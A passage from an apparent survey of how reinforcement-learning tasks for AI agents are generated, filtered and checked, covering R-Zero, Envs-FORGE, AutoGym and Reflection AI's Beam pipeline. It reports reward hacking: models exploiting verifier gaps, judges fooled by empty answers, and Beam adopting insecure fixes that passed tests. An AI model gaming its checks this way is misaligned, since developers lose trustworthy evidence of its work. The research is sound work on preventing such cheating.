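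The result also gives little support for matching the mix of tasks to real demand. The set without scenarios was much more evenly spread than the full set, and the agent trained on it scored only 1.1 points lower. A fairer experiment would build a broad mix and a narrow mix, each once with sound tasks and once with faulty ones, and train on the same number of tokens from each of the four sets.

### Zero noise

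Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines quality much more strictly, as "tasks that have zero noise in their rewards". This means that a task must not be misleading, broken or open to cheating, and that its verifier must always give the same answer the same reward. The company examined open-source terminal tasks for Beam, its first openly released model, and decided they fell short. It put its remaining tasks through repeated automatic checks and attempts to cheat.

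Beam's training was on a completely different scale from Tmax's.

| | Tmax, 9B model | Beam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 9 billion | 501.3 billion, of which 23.4 billion are active at a time |
| Hardware | 8 H100 nodes | About 10,500 GB300 processors |
| Length of RL | 2–3 days | 4 weeks |
| Rollouts | About 128,000, excluding discarded groups | More than 100 million |
| Tasks | 13,565 after repair | Nearly 1 million, including mathematics and other fields |

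These differences could explain much of the disagreement. A larger model is probably better at finding gaps in a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A fault that a 9B model rarely finds could become a reliable source of reward for Beam.

A longer run also gives the agent more chances to find a cheat and repeat it. Beam's figures work out to an average of more than 100 rollouts per task. The Tmax run used 4,000 groups from a collection more than three times that size, so it trained on most tasks once or not at all. The agent could still reuse a general trick across tasks, but it had little chance to perfect a cheat that worked on only one. Short runs can still fail, though. In another experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, five of ten training runs collapsed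 when the model discovered that certain answers, mostly empty ones, fooled its judge, and the habit became fixed within about 170 steps.

The budget also affects how much checking is worthwhile. A developer validates a task once, but a faulty task wastes resources every time the training program draws it. If a run reaches only half its tasks, discarding failures as they occur may take less effort than validating every task beforehand. Even a demanding check can be worthwhile when a run returns to each task many times.

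Scale can't explain everything, because Ivison et al. and Yao et al. both improved small models by checking tasks. Their results support removing the worst faults, but they don't show that every reward must be free of noise. Training a small model on the original and repaired Tmax tasks for several thousand steps would show whether the gap between the two widens as training continues. That would first require a more stable training method, since many of the Tmax team's early runs collapsed after about 300 steps.

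## Generators rewarded for making harder tasks

The generators behind Tmax and NexForge set the difficulty of their tasks in advance, so the tasks get easier for the agent as it improves. Some developers instead reward the generator, or keep its tasks, when the agent succeeds at a chosen rate. This rate is often about half, where the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1−p) for success rate p, is highest. Difficulty can then rise as the agent improves, but this method also rewards tasks that are hard only because they are confusing or broken.

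### One copy asks, the other answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of the same language model and no training questions. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. Each round has three stages:

1. The Challenger writes questions, the Solver answers each one ten times, and GRPO trains the Challenger using the reward below.
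2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 new questions. The Solver's most common answer to each becomes its label, meaning the answer that counts as correct. R-Zero keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
3. GRPO trains the Solver on these questions. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

The Challenger's reward for a question is

reward = max(0, 1 − 2|a − ½| − c/B).

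Here a is the share of the Solver's answers that match the most common one, B is the number of questions in the batch, and c is the size of the group of similarly worded questions that includes this one. If five of the ten answers agree, the first part of the reward is 1. If eight agree, it is 0.4, and if all ten agree, it is 0. When a quarter of the batch has nearly the same wording, each of those questions loses 0.25. Removing this repetition penalty lowered the Solver's average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8.

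The *R-Zero* project page gives scores for each of the first three rounds. For the 4B model, the table adds a fourth round from the paper and two estimates of how many of the model's labels were right. GPT-4o judged 200 questions per round and Gemini judged 500.

| Stage | Maths score, 4B | Maths score, 8B | Correct labels, GPT-4o (4B) | Correct labels, Gemini (4B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
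| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 | – | – |
| Untrained Challenger | 44.4 | 51.9 | – | – |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 | 79% | 71.0% |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 69% | 56.2% |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 | 63% | 48.8% |
| Round 4 | 46.5 | – | – | 42.2% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. For the 8B model, an untrained Challenger prompted to write hard competition problems was enough for about half of the total gain. Both models are from the Qwen family, and some Qwen models improve on old mathematics tests even with random rewards, so the comparison with the untrained Challenger is more informative than the total gain. Two Llama-based models gained only 2.7 and 2.1 points.

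Still, the 4B result is impressive for a system that uses no outside data. In one comparison, R-Zero averaged 49.9, while the same model trained on human-labeled problems averaged 50.6.

### How a vote turns a mistake into a label

Suppose the Solver answers a question ten times, and the right answer is 36. Five of its answers are 42, three are 36 and two are something else. The Challenger gets the full reward, because half the answers agree. The filter keeps the question with 42 as its label. Training then makes the Solver more likely to answer 42 and less likely to answer 36.

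A vote picks the right answer only when that answer is more common than every wrong one. This is usually true on easy questions, but as questions get harder, the Solver finds the right answer less often and may repeat a particular mistake more often. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, collecting more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to become the label.

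The reward doesn't distinguish these cases, since it is the same whether half the answers agree on a mistake or on the correct answer. The filter also discards questions with eight or more matching answers because they leave the Solver little to learn, though these questions probably have the most reliable labels. It also removes questions on which the answers vary widely, many of which are ambiguous. The filter helps overall, since training without it lowered scores.

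The questions got harder. The Solver from the first round scored 59% on the first round's questions and 47% on the third's, graded against GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o may be wrong about some of them, and Gemini's estimates of label accuracy are 8 to 14 points lower than GPT-4o's, but label accuracy declined steeply by both models' estimates.

Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels fully explain why the scores eventually fell. A 0.6B model got worse in its second round, when 53.4% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model improved in its third round even though only 48.8% were. They suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its own biases. Using one set of weights for both roles made the labels less accurate in every round, and the score fell from the second round on.

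### What carries over to agents

The loop can also be used outside mathematics. When Huang and colleagues stopped asking for mathematics questions, the 8B model's average on three general reasoning tests rose slightly, from 34.5 to 35.0. But these were still text questions with short answers.

Voting is a poor fit for most agent tasks. Two agents can write equally good notes to a finance director without sharing a sentence, so there may be no most common answer. Voting would also be expensive, because ten attempts at each of 8,000 tasks make 80,000 rollouts per round. At 100,000 tokens per rollout and $15 per million tokens, each round would cost about $120,000.

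Agents have an advantage because their environment can often show whether an attempt worked. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses this in a similar loop for coding tasks, where running the program gives the correct answer without a vote.

Aiming for uncertainty is also less useful for teaching tool use. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, calls uncertainty an indirect and often unreliable guide to learning when to use a tool. An agent can be unsure of an answer for reasons unrelated to its tools.

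### Difficulty in five tiers

General Agent replaces the vote with a program that checks a database. Prime Intellect uses GLM-5.1, without further training, as the task-writing agent, which it calls the synthesizer. The synthesizer revises each task until another model's pass rate falls within a set range.

The synthesizer starts a family of tasks by inventing a small business, such as a day spa, with a database and tools for using it. In the easiest spa task, a customer wants a Swedish massage with any available therapist. The synthesizer then makes as many as four harder versions, called tiers, by adding conditions, records, irrelevant tools or spelling mistakes. It has nine such methods and must use at least five per family.

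As usual, the reference solution must pass the verifier, and an attempt that does nothing must fail. GPT-5-mini then attempts the task 20 times, and the synthesizer revises the task if the pass rate falls outside the target band.

| Tier | Target pass rate | GPT-5-mini | GLM-5.1 | Steps in reference solution | Database records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t0 | 80–100% | 92.8% | 96.1% | 2.5 | 10 |
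| t1 | 60–80% | 75.7% | 92.8% | 8.7 | 23 |
| t2 | 40–60% | 60.1% | 89.5% | 13.3 | 240 |
| t3 | 20–40% | 40.7% | 86.3% | 17.2 | 323 |
| t4 | 0–20% | 25.1% | 79.2% | 20.5 | 437 |

The result was 4,504 tasks in 1,040 families, with 8,159 different tools. Families averaged about 4.3 tasks each, so some stopped before the fifth tier.

Prime Intellect says that GPT-5-mini's pass rates fall within the target bands, but the averages for the top three tiers are slightly above their bands. Luck may explain this if the published figures come from fresh attempts. A task with a true pass rate of 30% will produce four or fewer successes in 20 attempts, few enough to qualify for the hardest tier, about 24% of the time. A synthesizer that keeps revising and retesting a task has several chances to get a result that low.

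The difficulty tiers also depend on the model used to set them. GLM-5.1's median pass rate on the hardest tier was 98%, so it would learn almost nothing from most of those tasks. Prime Intellect plans to generate further tasks from that tier, using a stronger model to measure difficulty.

A 30B Qwen model trained with RL on every tier but the easiest raised its average reward from 30% to about 70% over 200 steps. This shows that a model can learn the tasks, but not that the skills transfer. The evidence for transfer comes from supervised fine-tuning of a Nemotron base model on 4,417 of GLM-5.1's rollouts. Its score rose from 18.9% to 52.3% on BFCL-v3 and from 0.6% to 12.1% on part of MCP-Atlas, which uses real services. The model could barely call tools before this training, so learning the tool-call format may account for much of the gain. Neither experiment compared the tiers with an equal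 number of tasks that hadn't gone through the pass-rate check.

### Harder, easier or just different

A generator that can only add difficulty has no use for a seed task that the agent always fails. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, let theirs simplify such tasks. For each of 100 command-line seeds, the system measures the current agent's pass rate p and considers making the task harder, easier or different. It can make each change in depth, by working on the same skills, or in breadth, by moving to neighbouring ones. It predicts the new pass rate as

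predicted rate = p + change × strength, limited to between 0 and 1.

The change is −0.25 for harder, +0.25 for easier and 0 for different. The strength is 1 in depth and 0.65 in breadth. Each option then gets a score:

score = exp(−(predicted rate − 0.5)² ÷ (2 × 0.2²)).

An option scores 1 if its predicted success rate is 50%, and less as the rate moves away from 50% in either direction. An optimisation program picks the option with the predicted rate closest to 50%, though it can also take into account targets for covering particular skills. Seed tasks with success rates between about 42% and 58% become different tasks of similar difficulty, while those above that range become harder and those below it become easier.

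The paper gives several examples:

| Seed task | Pass rate | Choice | Predicted rate | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge contact details from three files | 100% | Harder | 75% | Exact rules for sorting, missing values and quotation marks |
| Summarise log files with a script | 74.7% | Harder | 49.7% | Nested folders, unusual file names and structured output |
| Repair chess records and solve puzzles | 53.3% | Different | 53.3% | One new game with one illegal move |
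| Install and monitor a logging service | 0% | Easier | 25% | Analysis of saved logs instead of a live service |

A model then rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and environment together. The task enters training only if the reference solution passes.

Wu and colleagues compared this with three fixed recipes. Few-shot generation produces a close variant of the seed. Self-Instruct, adapted here from text instructions, creates a related task in the same field. Evol-Instruct always makes the seed deeper or broader. Each method used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 accepted tasks. The researchers then trained a 35B Qwen model on each set with GRPO.

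| Training tasks | tb-core | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
| Few-shot | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

Envs-FORGE came first on all three benchmarks, but it led the next-best recipe by only 1.3 to 2.4 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the lead amounts to about two of the 89 tasks. The paper gives no margins of error, and training was very short, with one pass over 100 tasks at eight rollouts each, or 800 rollouts in total.

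The experiment also can't show that the selection rule caused the lead, because Envs-FORGE was the only method able to make tasks easier and its prompts gave more detailed instructions about what to preserve and edit. Wu and colleagues list a comparison without the selection rule as future work. They describe the 0.25 shifts as assumptions for ranking the options, not measured effects.

The optimiser's total score for the 100 seeds was 49.9. If the agent had passed every seed either always or never, the best possible total would have been about 45.8. This suggests that most seeds were probably far from the target, with the agent passing them almost always or almost never. Even if the predictions were right, one step of 0.25 would only bring these seeds to a pass rate of around 25% or 75%.

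Predicted pass rates can be far off, as the chess task shows. The original task required the agent to repair several games, find tactical patterns and solve puzzles. The new instruction gives both the illegal move, 15. Kf9, and its correction, 15. Kf1. The new version removed most of the work, but the predicted pass rate didn't change.

### Hard for the wrong reasons

A low pass rate doesn't show where the difficulty comes from. *AutoGym* calls difficulty "cosmetic" when it lies mostly in convoluted phrasing. If a model writes a task in one pass, a similar model can often solve it once it has untangled the request. Misspellings, one of General Agent's nine methods, may add cosmetic difficulty too. They are realistic in moderation, but learning to read "treaments" doesn't make an agent better at booking appointments.

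Hidden requirements lower the pass rate more effectively. Prime Intellect describes a spa task with a $195 budget, but the budget in the customer's message is $200. If the verifier enforces the lower figure, an agent that spends $198 fails even though it did what the customer asked. Envs-FORGE guards against hidden requirements by instructing its generator to state every value the tests check. The chess task may be an example of this rule being taken too far.

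In other cases the requirement is visible but odd. The hardest spa task involves a pregnant customer who wants a massage with soft pressure. GLM-5.1 usually booked the "Prenatal Massage", which the database lists as medium pressure, but the verifier required the "Couples Massage", which is light. Prime Intellect interprets this as the model relying on general knowledge over the data, which is a real weakness. But a sensible employee might have asked the customer, and her message rules that out by saying to book without checking first. The 22% pass rate doesn't show whether the task taught careful reading or an arbitrary rule.

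Some tasks are impossible or wrongly scored. AutoGym generated 350 office tasks at a difficult setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 0.30 on 57% of them (about 200). After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained, and only 39% (about 109) were that hard. A generator rewarded for low scores would have been rewarded for many of those faults.

### Fixing the solution path first

AutoGym addresses this by starting from its blueprint of the solution. In its procurement example, a manager asks whether his Asia-Pacific vendors are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The blueprint already specifies the steps: select the right deliveries, calculate the share that arrived on time, find the company's target and compare the two. The answer is that 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) arrived on time, below the 90% target.

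AutoGym then makes that path harder to follow. The delivery log shows only 50 rows per page, some records carry an outdated product label, and a second policy sets an 85% target for something else. The request is vague, but AutoGym records each detail it removes and where the agent can find it in the environment. The agent therefore has more work to do, but isn't held to a requirement it can't discover. AutoGym calculates the answer from the finished database and checks that none of the distractions makes another answer equally defensible.

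These checks depend on consistent data. In the paper's school example, the agent has to find schools that miss an 85% target. One row lists 20 of 24 evaluations as complete, which is 83.3%, but gives the rate as 84.6%. The verifier accepts errors of up to half a percentage point, so an agent that recalculated the rate from the counts would be marked wrong.

A valid path also doesn't guarantee useful difficulty. AutoGym's harder setting uses vaguer requests, more complicated tasks and more distractions. Compared with the easier setting, it raised the share of tasks that were hard for Claude from 10.0% to 39.0%, but cut the share of medium tasks (mean scores between 0.30 and 0.80) from 34.7% to 10.0%. *AutoGym* presents the change as moving tasks closer to the limit of the model's ability. The easier setting may have been better for RL, since most tasks in the harder set had very high or very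 low scores.

AutoGym can adjust difficulty between rounds, relaxing any type of difficulty on which the agent's success rate is below 0.30 and strengthening any on which it is above 0.80. The evidence that this helps training is limited. An 8B model's reward rose over 500 steps on 600 generated tasks, but there is no result from an outside benchmark.

### Drifting toward one kind of hard

Training a generator with rewards makes it produce more of whatever kind of task earned them. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that over long runs a generator of theorem-proving problems drifted toward artificially complex ones that didn't help the solver. They added a third role, a guide that scores each problem for its relevance to unsolved target problems and for how clean and natural it is.

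R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions within one batch, so it can miss questions that reword the same procedure or repeat earlier batches. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls such apparent variety a "diversity illusion" and identifies it as a key cause of collapse. It adds a memory of earlier questions and compares questions by the skills they require.

Even varied tasks of equal difficulty can differ in what they teach. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a generator when learning a task would change the solver's weights in roughly the same direction as learning a set of reference problems. With a 7B coding model, this beat a reward for difficulty by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The gain in mathematics varied a lot between runs, and it comes partly from targeting that subject, since the reference set was 32 mathematics problems.

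The new reward caused its own drift. In a theorem-proving version, the generator could see its reference theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible problems it wrote were close copies of that theorem, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

### Only what the generator can check

Improving the reward may matter less than controlling which tasks enter training. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested several rewards for generators and solvers on two kinds of coding task. Removing the filter on generated tasks led to irreversible collapse under every reward tested.

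A filter is limited to the checks the system can make. In General Agent, one model writes the instruction, the reference solution and the verifier, so all three can contain the same mistake. AutoGym checks definite answers with programs and open-ended work with judging models.

This limits the kinds of difficulty that a generator can safely add. It can tighten a budget, enlarge a database or add another condition, because a program can still check the result. It is much harder to create a report-writing task that requires better judgement and to confirm that this requirement is why scores fell. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that difficulty is poorly defined when nothing outside the model can verify success. A generator rewarded by a judging model could lower an agent's scores by finding subjects on which the judge is harsh or inconsistent.

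## Filtering millions of tasks: the Beam model

Developers who can't get a generator to write only good tasks can collect far more than they need and discard the bad ones. Reflection AI gathered several million tasks for Beam, its 501-billion-parameter model, from open-source collections, commercial vendors and its own generators, then cut them to nearly one million for RL. The vendors' tasks were good but expensive, and the open-source ones needed heavy filtering.

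### Good tasks and hard tasks

Reflection AI aims for rewards with no noise, but parts of its definition of quality depend on the model. A task fails if the model can answer it without written reasoning, or if the model has already cheated on it successfully. A task that passes for one model may therefore fail for a later one.

Difficulty also depends on the model. A task is too hard if all or most rollouts in a group score zero, and too easy if all or most get full marks. Reflection AI also tries to make sure that the score reflects the task's difficulty. A hard task looks easy if the answer has leaked into the question, and an easy task looks impossible if a website is blocked or the agent's computer has too little memory. On the invoice task, a spreadsheet program that kept crashing would produce a pass rate of zero, and a filter based only on pass rates would label the task "too hard".

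### One command-line task from start to finish

Reflection AI's synthetic terminal tasks go through six stages:

1. **Seed.** A model reads web pages and keeps those that could supply material for work in a terminal. A program can also create a seed by drawing from lists of subjects and task properties.
2. **Description.** A model turns the seed into a request. Settings control the tone, which can be technical, informal or conversational, and how much the request spells out.
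3. **Construction.** A coding agent builds the environment, reference solution and verifier. Automatic checks and a judging model review the result, and the agent has ten rounds to fix any problems before the pipeline gives up on the task.
4. **Repeated runs.** The reference solution must earn the full reward in five runs out of five. Doing nothing must earn zero in five out of five.
5. **Rollouts.** A strong model attempts the task, and Reflection AI discards the task if every attempt fails. A judge reads the successful rollouts for signs of cheating or problems such as missing tools.
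6. **Attack.** Another agent gets a list of known ways to cheat and tries to earn the full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. If it succeeds, the task goes.

In one example, the agent has to merge two branches of a software project, one that adds user authentication and one that adds logging. The short version of the task is three sentences long. The detailed version adds rules about what the agent may delete or install, and requires the project's own tests to cover both new features. Few people would infer the test requirement from the short version, so the verifier has to match whichever version the agent sees. Reflection AI says vaguer requests should leave out only what an agent can easily work out from the context, the environment or common sense.

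Running each check five times catches verifiers that give different results for the same work, but it often misses mild cases. A reference solution that fails one time in ten still has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row.

The judging model applies more than 15 quality checks. Human experts compare its verdicts with their own to find checks that don't work as intended. New faults also led to new checks. For example, in some synthetic tasks the agent was supposed to study a program only by running it, but could open the file and work out how it was built.

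Reflection AI continued filtering during training, removing tasks when it saw new kinds of cheating. For software and terminal work, a judge reviewed every solution that passed the verifier, and a solution it flagged received no more reward than a failed attempt of the same length. The finished model still sometimes took shortcuts. In 6 of 44 episodes in an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, Beam adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests.

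### Unclear requests and faulty verifiers

For software tasks, Reflection AI used two auditing agents to look for opposite mistakes. One looks for verifiers that reject valid work. It reads the request and the project, checks whether more than one solution would be reasonable, and, where practical, writes an alternative to test whether the verifier accepts it. On the invoice task, it might write "Harlow Limited" where the stored answer has "Harlow Ltd".

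The other agent looks for verifiers that accept incomplete work. It lists what the request requires before it sees the hidden tests, so the tests don't influence the list. It then checks whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and tries to pass the tests with part of the work missing. For the invoices, it might leave out the amounts owed.

Running alternative solutions is more informative than asking a model whether a verifier looks right. It also addresses the weakness *VerifierBench* found, where models test their verifiers on solutions that share the verifiers' mistakes.

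Before these audits, a model gives the text of each software task a stricter review. It checks whether the agent can work out every tested requirement, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether the tests would fail trivial or incomplete solutions. The model repeats each check three times without seeing the reference solution, and a task is rejected if it fails any check even once.

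This rule discards many sound tasks. If each of the model's nine answers has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound task, and the errors are independent, the task has only a 63% chance of passing. That loss is acceptable for a developer with millions of candidates, but not for one with a few hundred.

### Guesses and wrong answers

Mathematics and science questions usually have short answers, which are easy to check but also easy to guess. Reflection AI removed yes/no and multiple-choice questions, questions with only a few possible answers, and questions whose answers were unusually common in the collection, such as 0, 1 or π.

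Guessable questions are a particular problem for methods that choose tasks by pass rate. If a model picks at random from four options, its pass rate is 25% and the question gets a fairly high learnability score of 0.19. A group of eight rollouts has a 90% chance of containing at least one success, so GRPO will usually reinforce guessing.

Other questions have several acceptable answers. If the reference answer is 3.5 m/s, a judge may accept 3.51 m/s one time and reject it the next. Two students can reason identically but get different rewards because one uses 9.8 m/s² for gravity and the other uses 9.81 m/s². Reflection AI kept many such questions by rewriting them to state the units, precision and constants.

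A wrong reference answer is harder to detect. For some questions, Reflection AI had several models work out the answer independently and kept the question only if they agreed. But models can agree on a wrong answer, as *R-Zero* showed. Reflection AI also compared a strong model with a weak one, an idea it took from *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025). If the weak model gives the reference answer more often than the strong one, that answer is probably wrong. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the weak model memorised the faulty question and answer during earlier training.

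They gave each model 16 attempts per question. They discarded questions that the weak model got right at least 15 times, questions that the strong model never got right, and questions on which the weak model did better than the strong one. These rules, along with further limits for mathematics and science, cut the collection from 209,600 questions to 91,900.

The comparison works best when one model is much better than the other. If both have a 50% chance of answering a sound question correctly, the weak model will get more right over 16 attempts each about 43% of the time, by luck. Reflection AI keeps a web-search question only if the strong model's success rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeds. Taken literally, the second condition also keeps questions that neither model can answer, so other checks have to remove the broken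 ones.

Some search questions had answers that a model could recall without searching, and others depended on pages that the search tool couldn't reach.

For science questions adapted from online forums, Reflection AI tried to work out why attempts failed. A model attempts each question several times, and a later step reviews the question, reference answer and graded attempts together. If several attempts agree with each other but not with the reference, the reference may be wrong. If a rejected answer makes sense under another reading of the question, the question is ambiguous. If equivalent answers got different grades, the judge made a grading error. Failures count as evidence of real difficulty only if none of these problems explains them.

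### Removing features from working software

Reflection AI also made software tasks by taking working features out of existing projects. An agent studies a project, chooses a substantial feature, and removes its code and tests. The request describes what the missing feature should do, and the agent in training has to rebuild it.

*SWE-smith* keeps a bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail. Reflection AI instead removed a feature and required all of the project's remaining tests to pass. A separate set of hidden tests had to fail while the feature was missing and pass when the original code was restored. Reflection AI designed these hidden tests to accept different ways of building the feature. Each task also had to pass three separate trials of its environment.

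These tasks often span several files and subsystems, so they require more design work than repairing a small bug. Copies of the deleted code can also survive elsewhere in the environment and give away the answer. To prevent this, Reflection AI rebuilt files generated from the old code, scanned for remaining copies, and had agents search for other leaks.

*Change2Task* (2026) provides some evidence that removing a change from today's code preserves a task's difficulty. Its generator takes changes that developers made, including bug fixes and new features, and removes their effects from the current version of the project. It made 900 tasks from 1,130 such changes. Four coding agents solved 41.1% of the tasks in both their original and reconstructed forms, and the result for a given task matched 89.7% of the time.

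Beam's generator has more freedom because an agent chooses what to remove. The agent may favour features that are easy to separate from the rest of the program, which are probably also easier to put back than closely connected ones.

### Office tasks and a second opinion

Reflection AI's generator of office tasks resembles WorkGenesis. It pairs a real professional document from the web with an occupation from O*NET, and an agent builds the rest: a request in a manager's voice, other reference files, a model answer and a weighted rubric. The real document must stay unchanged. Eight automatic checks and nine judged criteria then determine whether the task is acceptable, and the agent has up to ten rounds to revise it.

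In WorkGenesis, one model does all the writing and checking. Reflection AI also used related models to write its tasks and judge them during construction, but it then had a model from a different family check each task for five kinds of defect, with three votes per task. About 42% of the tasks that had passed the first checks also passed this one.

This suggests that related models miss many of the same faults. But the second model may have been too strict, so some of the other 58% may have been good. A human audit of a few hundred rejected tasks would help settle the question.

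Two kinds of attacker then test the surviving tasks. One sees the rubric and looks for ways to collect points without doing the job. The other sees only what an ordinary agent would see, and looks for missing information and unintended shortcuts. Two judges examine the same finished files. One checks whether they satisfy the rubric, and the other checks whether they achieve the purpose of the work.

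Suppose the note to the finance director names all seven unpaid invoices and gives the correct total, but recommends paying a supplier whose account is in dispute. The first judge might give it full marks while the second rejects it. Their disagreement would show that the rubric needs another criterion.

During training, a judge with access to tools scores each criterion, opening files and checking calculations where necessary. The reward is 1 if the total score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Reflection AI chose the threshold through experiments on how stable and effective training was. Beam gets no partial credit, unlike the agents trained on *SandMLE*'s tasks.

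### Duplicates that share their wording

A collection of millions of tasks contains many repeats. To find them, Reflection AI breaks each text into overlapping sequences of seven characters, called 7-grams, and calculates the Jaccard similarity:

J = number of 7-grams in both texts ÷ number of 7-grams in either text.

For example, "list unpaid bills" has 17 characters, including spaces, and so has 11 seven-character sequences: "list un", "ist unp" and so on, up to "d bills". "List unpaid bill" has ten, all of which also occur in the longer phrase. The similarity is therefore 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91.

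Two training tasks count as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.95, so both phrases would stay. If one of the texts comes from an evaluation, the threshold is 0.80, and the training text would be removed. The lower threshold makes sense because a leaked test question can distort a score, while a repeated training task mostly wastes computing.

Comparing every pair of texts in a collection this large would take too long. Instead, MinHash reduces each text's set of 7-grams to a short signature, and the program calculates the exact similarity only for pairs whose signatures are similar. This shortcut can miss some duplicates.

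A near-copy needs only a few small edits to pass this rule. Changing one character in the middle of a text alters seven of its 7-grams. In a 1,000-character task, changing four widely separated characters typically lowers the similarity to about 0.945, just below the threshold for training tasks. If a generator reuses a template and changes only the date and three amounts, every copy could therefore pass the filter.

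The filter misses paraphrases completely. "Find overdue invoices" and "list unpaid bills" share no 7-grams, so their similarity is zero. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar filter caught almost none of the duplicates of this kind in an open model's training data. These were items that were worded differently from a benchmark question but required the same solution. A MinHash filter with a threshold of 0.8, combined with a check for shared 13-grams, removed 0.09% of the duplicates of questions from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and none of the duplicates of questions from MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

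Lowering the threshold would catch more paraphrases but also remove tasks that merely look alike. Cheng and colleagues found that matching shared sequences often flagged different questions that had the same opening or template. They instead removed a question only if its whole text appeared inside another.

### Labels for tracking variety

Reflection AI labeled terminal tasks to find repetition that the 7-gram rule would miss. It used 460 labels: 182 subjects in 20 categories, 244 task properties in 14 groups, and 34 instruction styles in 7 groups. The properties include the task's purpose, the starting state of the environment, any constraints, and the type of result. A task can have several purposes.

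Reflection AI used the labels together with embeddings to remove tasks built from the same template. The labels also show where a collection has gaps, much like the factor coverage that *EvoSyn* measured, but they can't reveal a kind of work that nobody thought to create a label for. Reflection AI didn't test whether covering more labels produced a better agent.

To vary the university mathematics questions, a model first designed courses in 38 areas, divided each course into 8 to 12 modules and listed the concepts in each module. The generator then wrote questions around chosen combinations of concepts, some within one module and others across different courses.

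### What changed during training

Beam reliably solved about 10% of its competitive-programming problems at the start of RL and about 70% by the end. These were training problems, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with them, though Beam's scores on separate coding tests also rose. The gain also shows how quickly a good collection of problems can become too easy to be useful for training.

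Reflection AI generated some search tasks by starting from a Wikipedia page and adding linked facts until only that page fitted the question. These tasks were useful early in Beam's development, but most were too easy for it by the end of its training.

Beam nevertheless got better at search before RL included any search tasks. Its score on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information on the web, rose from 50.1 when the run was 27% complete to 57.9 at 83%. Until then, RL had for long stretches covered only mathematics, science and programming.

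Beam could already search and use the tools when RL began, because the SFT phase had included examples from every training domain. But SFT had ended by the first of these measurements, so the later gain most likely came from practice on other tasks. The model may have become better at breaking down problems or at persisting with long ones.

Beam's score on DeepSWE, a test made up of original software engineering tasks, also rose, from 35% when the run was 79% complete to 41% at the end. Reflection AI had added harder software tasks 83% of the way through the run. Those tasks could have caused the improvement, but so could the extra training or the search tasks added at about the same time.

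### Which filters mattered

The same problem applies to the whole collection. Reflection AI trained one large model on tasks that had passed dozens of checks, while changing the mix of tasks five times. It didn't train a matching model on unfiltered tasks, or on tasks filtered with just one check left out. Beam's results show that a model can learn a great deal from a heavily filtered collection, but not how much the filtering contributed or which checks were worth running.

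Repeating a four-week run on 10,500 processors to test each filter would be far too expensive. Smaller experiments can at least show which filters deserve attention, and Cheng and colleagues ran one on difficulty. They trained a 7B model for 200 steps on either mathematics problems of all difficulties or mostly hard ones. The table shows scores on mathematics, coding and questions about tables.

| Test | Full range | Mostly hard |
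| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

Harder problems improved all three mathematics scores but lowered the score on HumanEval, an easy coding test, by 9.2 points. A developer who measured only mathematics would have judged the filter successful. Beam trained on many kinds of work, which may have protected it from this effect, but only a comparison could confirm that.

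Studies of filters for SFT data disagree. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that a small model did better when trained on all rollouts from synthetic terminal tasks than when trained only on successful ones. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), keeping only successful rollouts made little difference on easier tasks (56.4 versus 56.0) and helped somewhat more on harder ones (55.4 versus 53.2), though the margins of error were 2 to 3 points. These results are weak evidence about RL, because a failed rollout can still contain many sensible steps for a model to imitate in SFT.

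Evidence on noisy rewards in RL is more relevant to Reflection AI's demand for zero noise. In the coding experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversing the test results for 20% of whole groups lowered the average score by less than one point, although the confidence interval included losses of up to 2.9 points.

But in those experiments, the groups to corrupt were chosen anew each time the model returned to a problem, so the errors could average out. A broken task usually has the same fault every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested fixed errors by giving mathematics problems wrong reference answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were.

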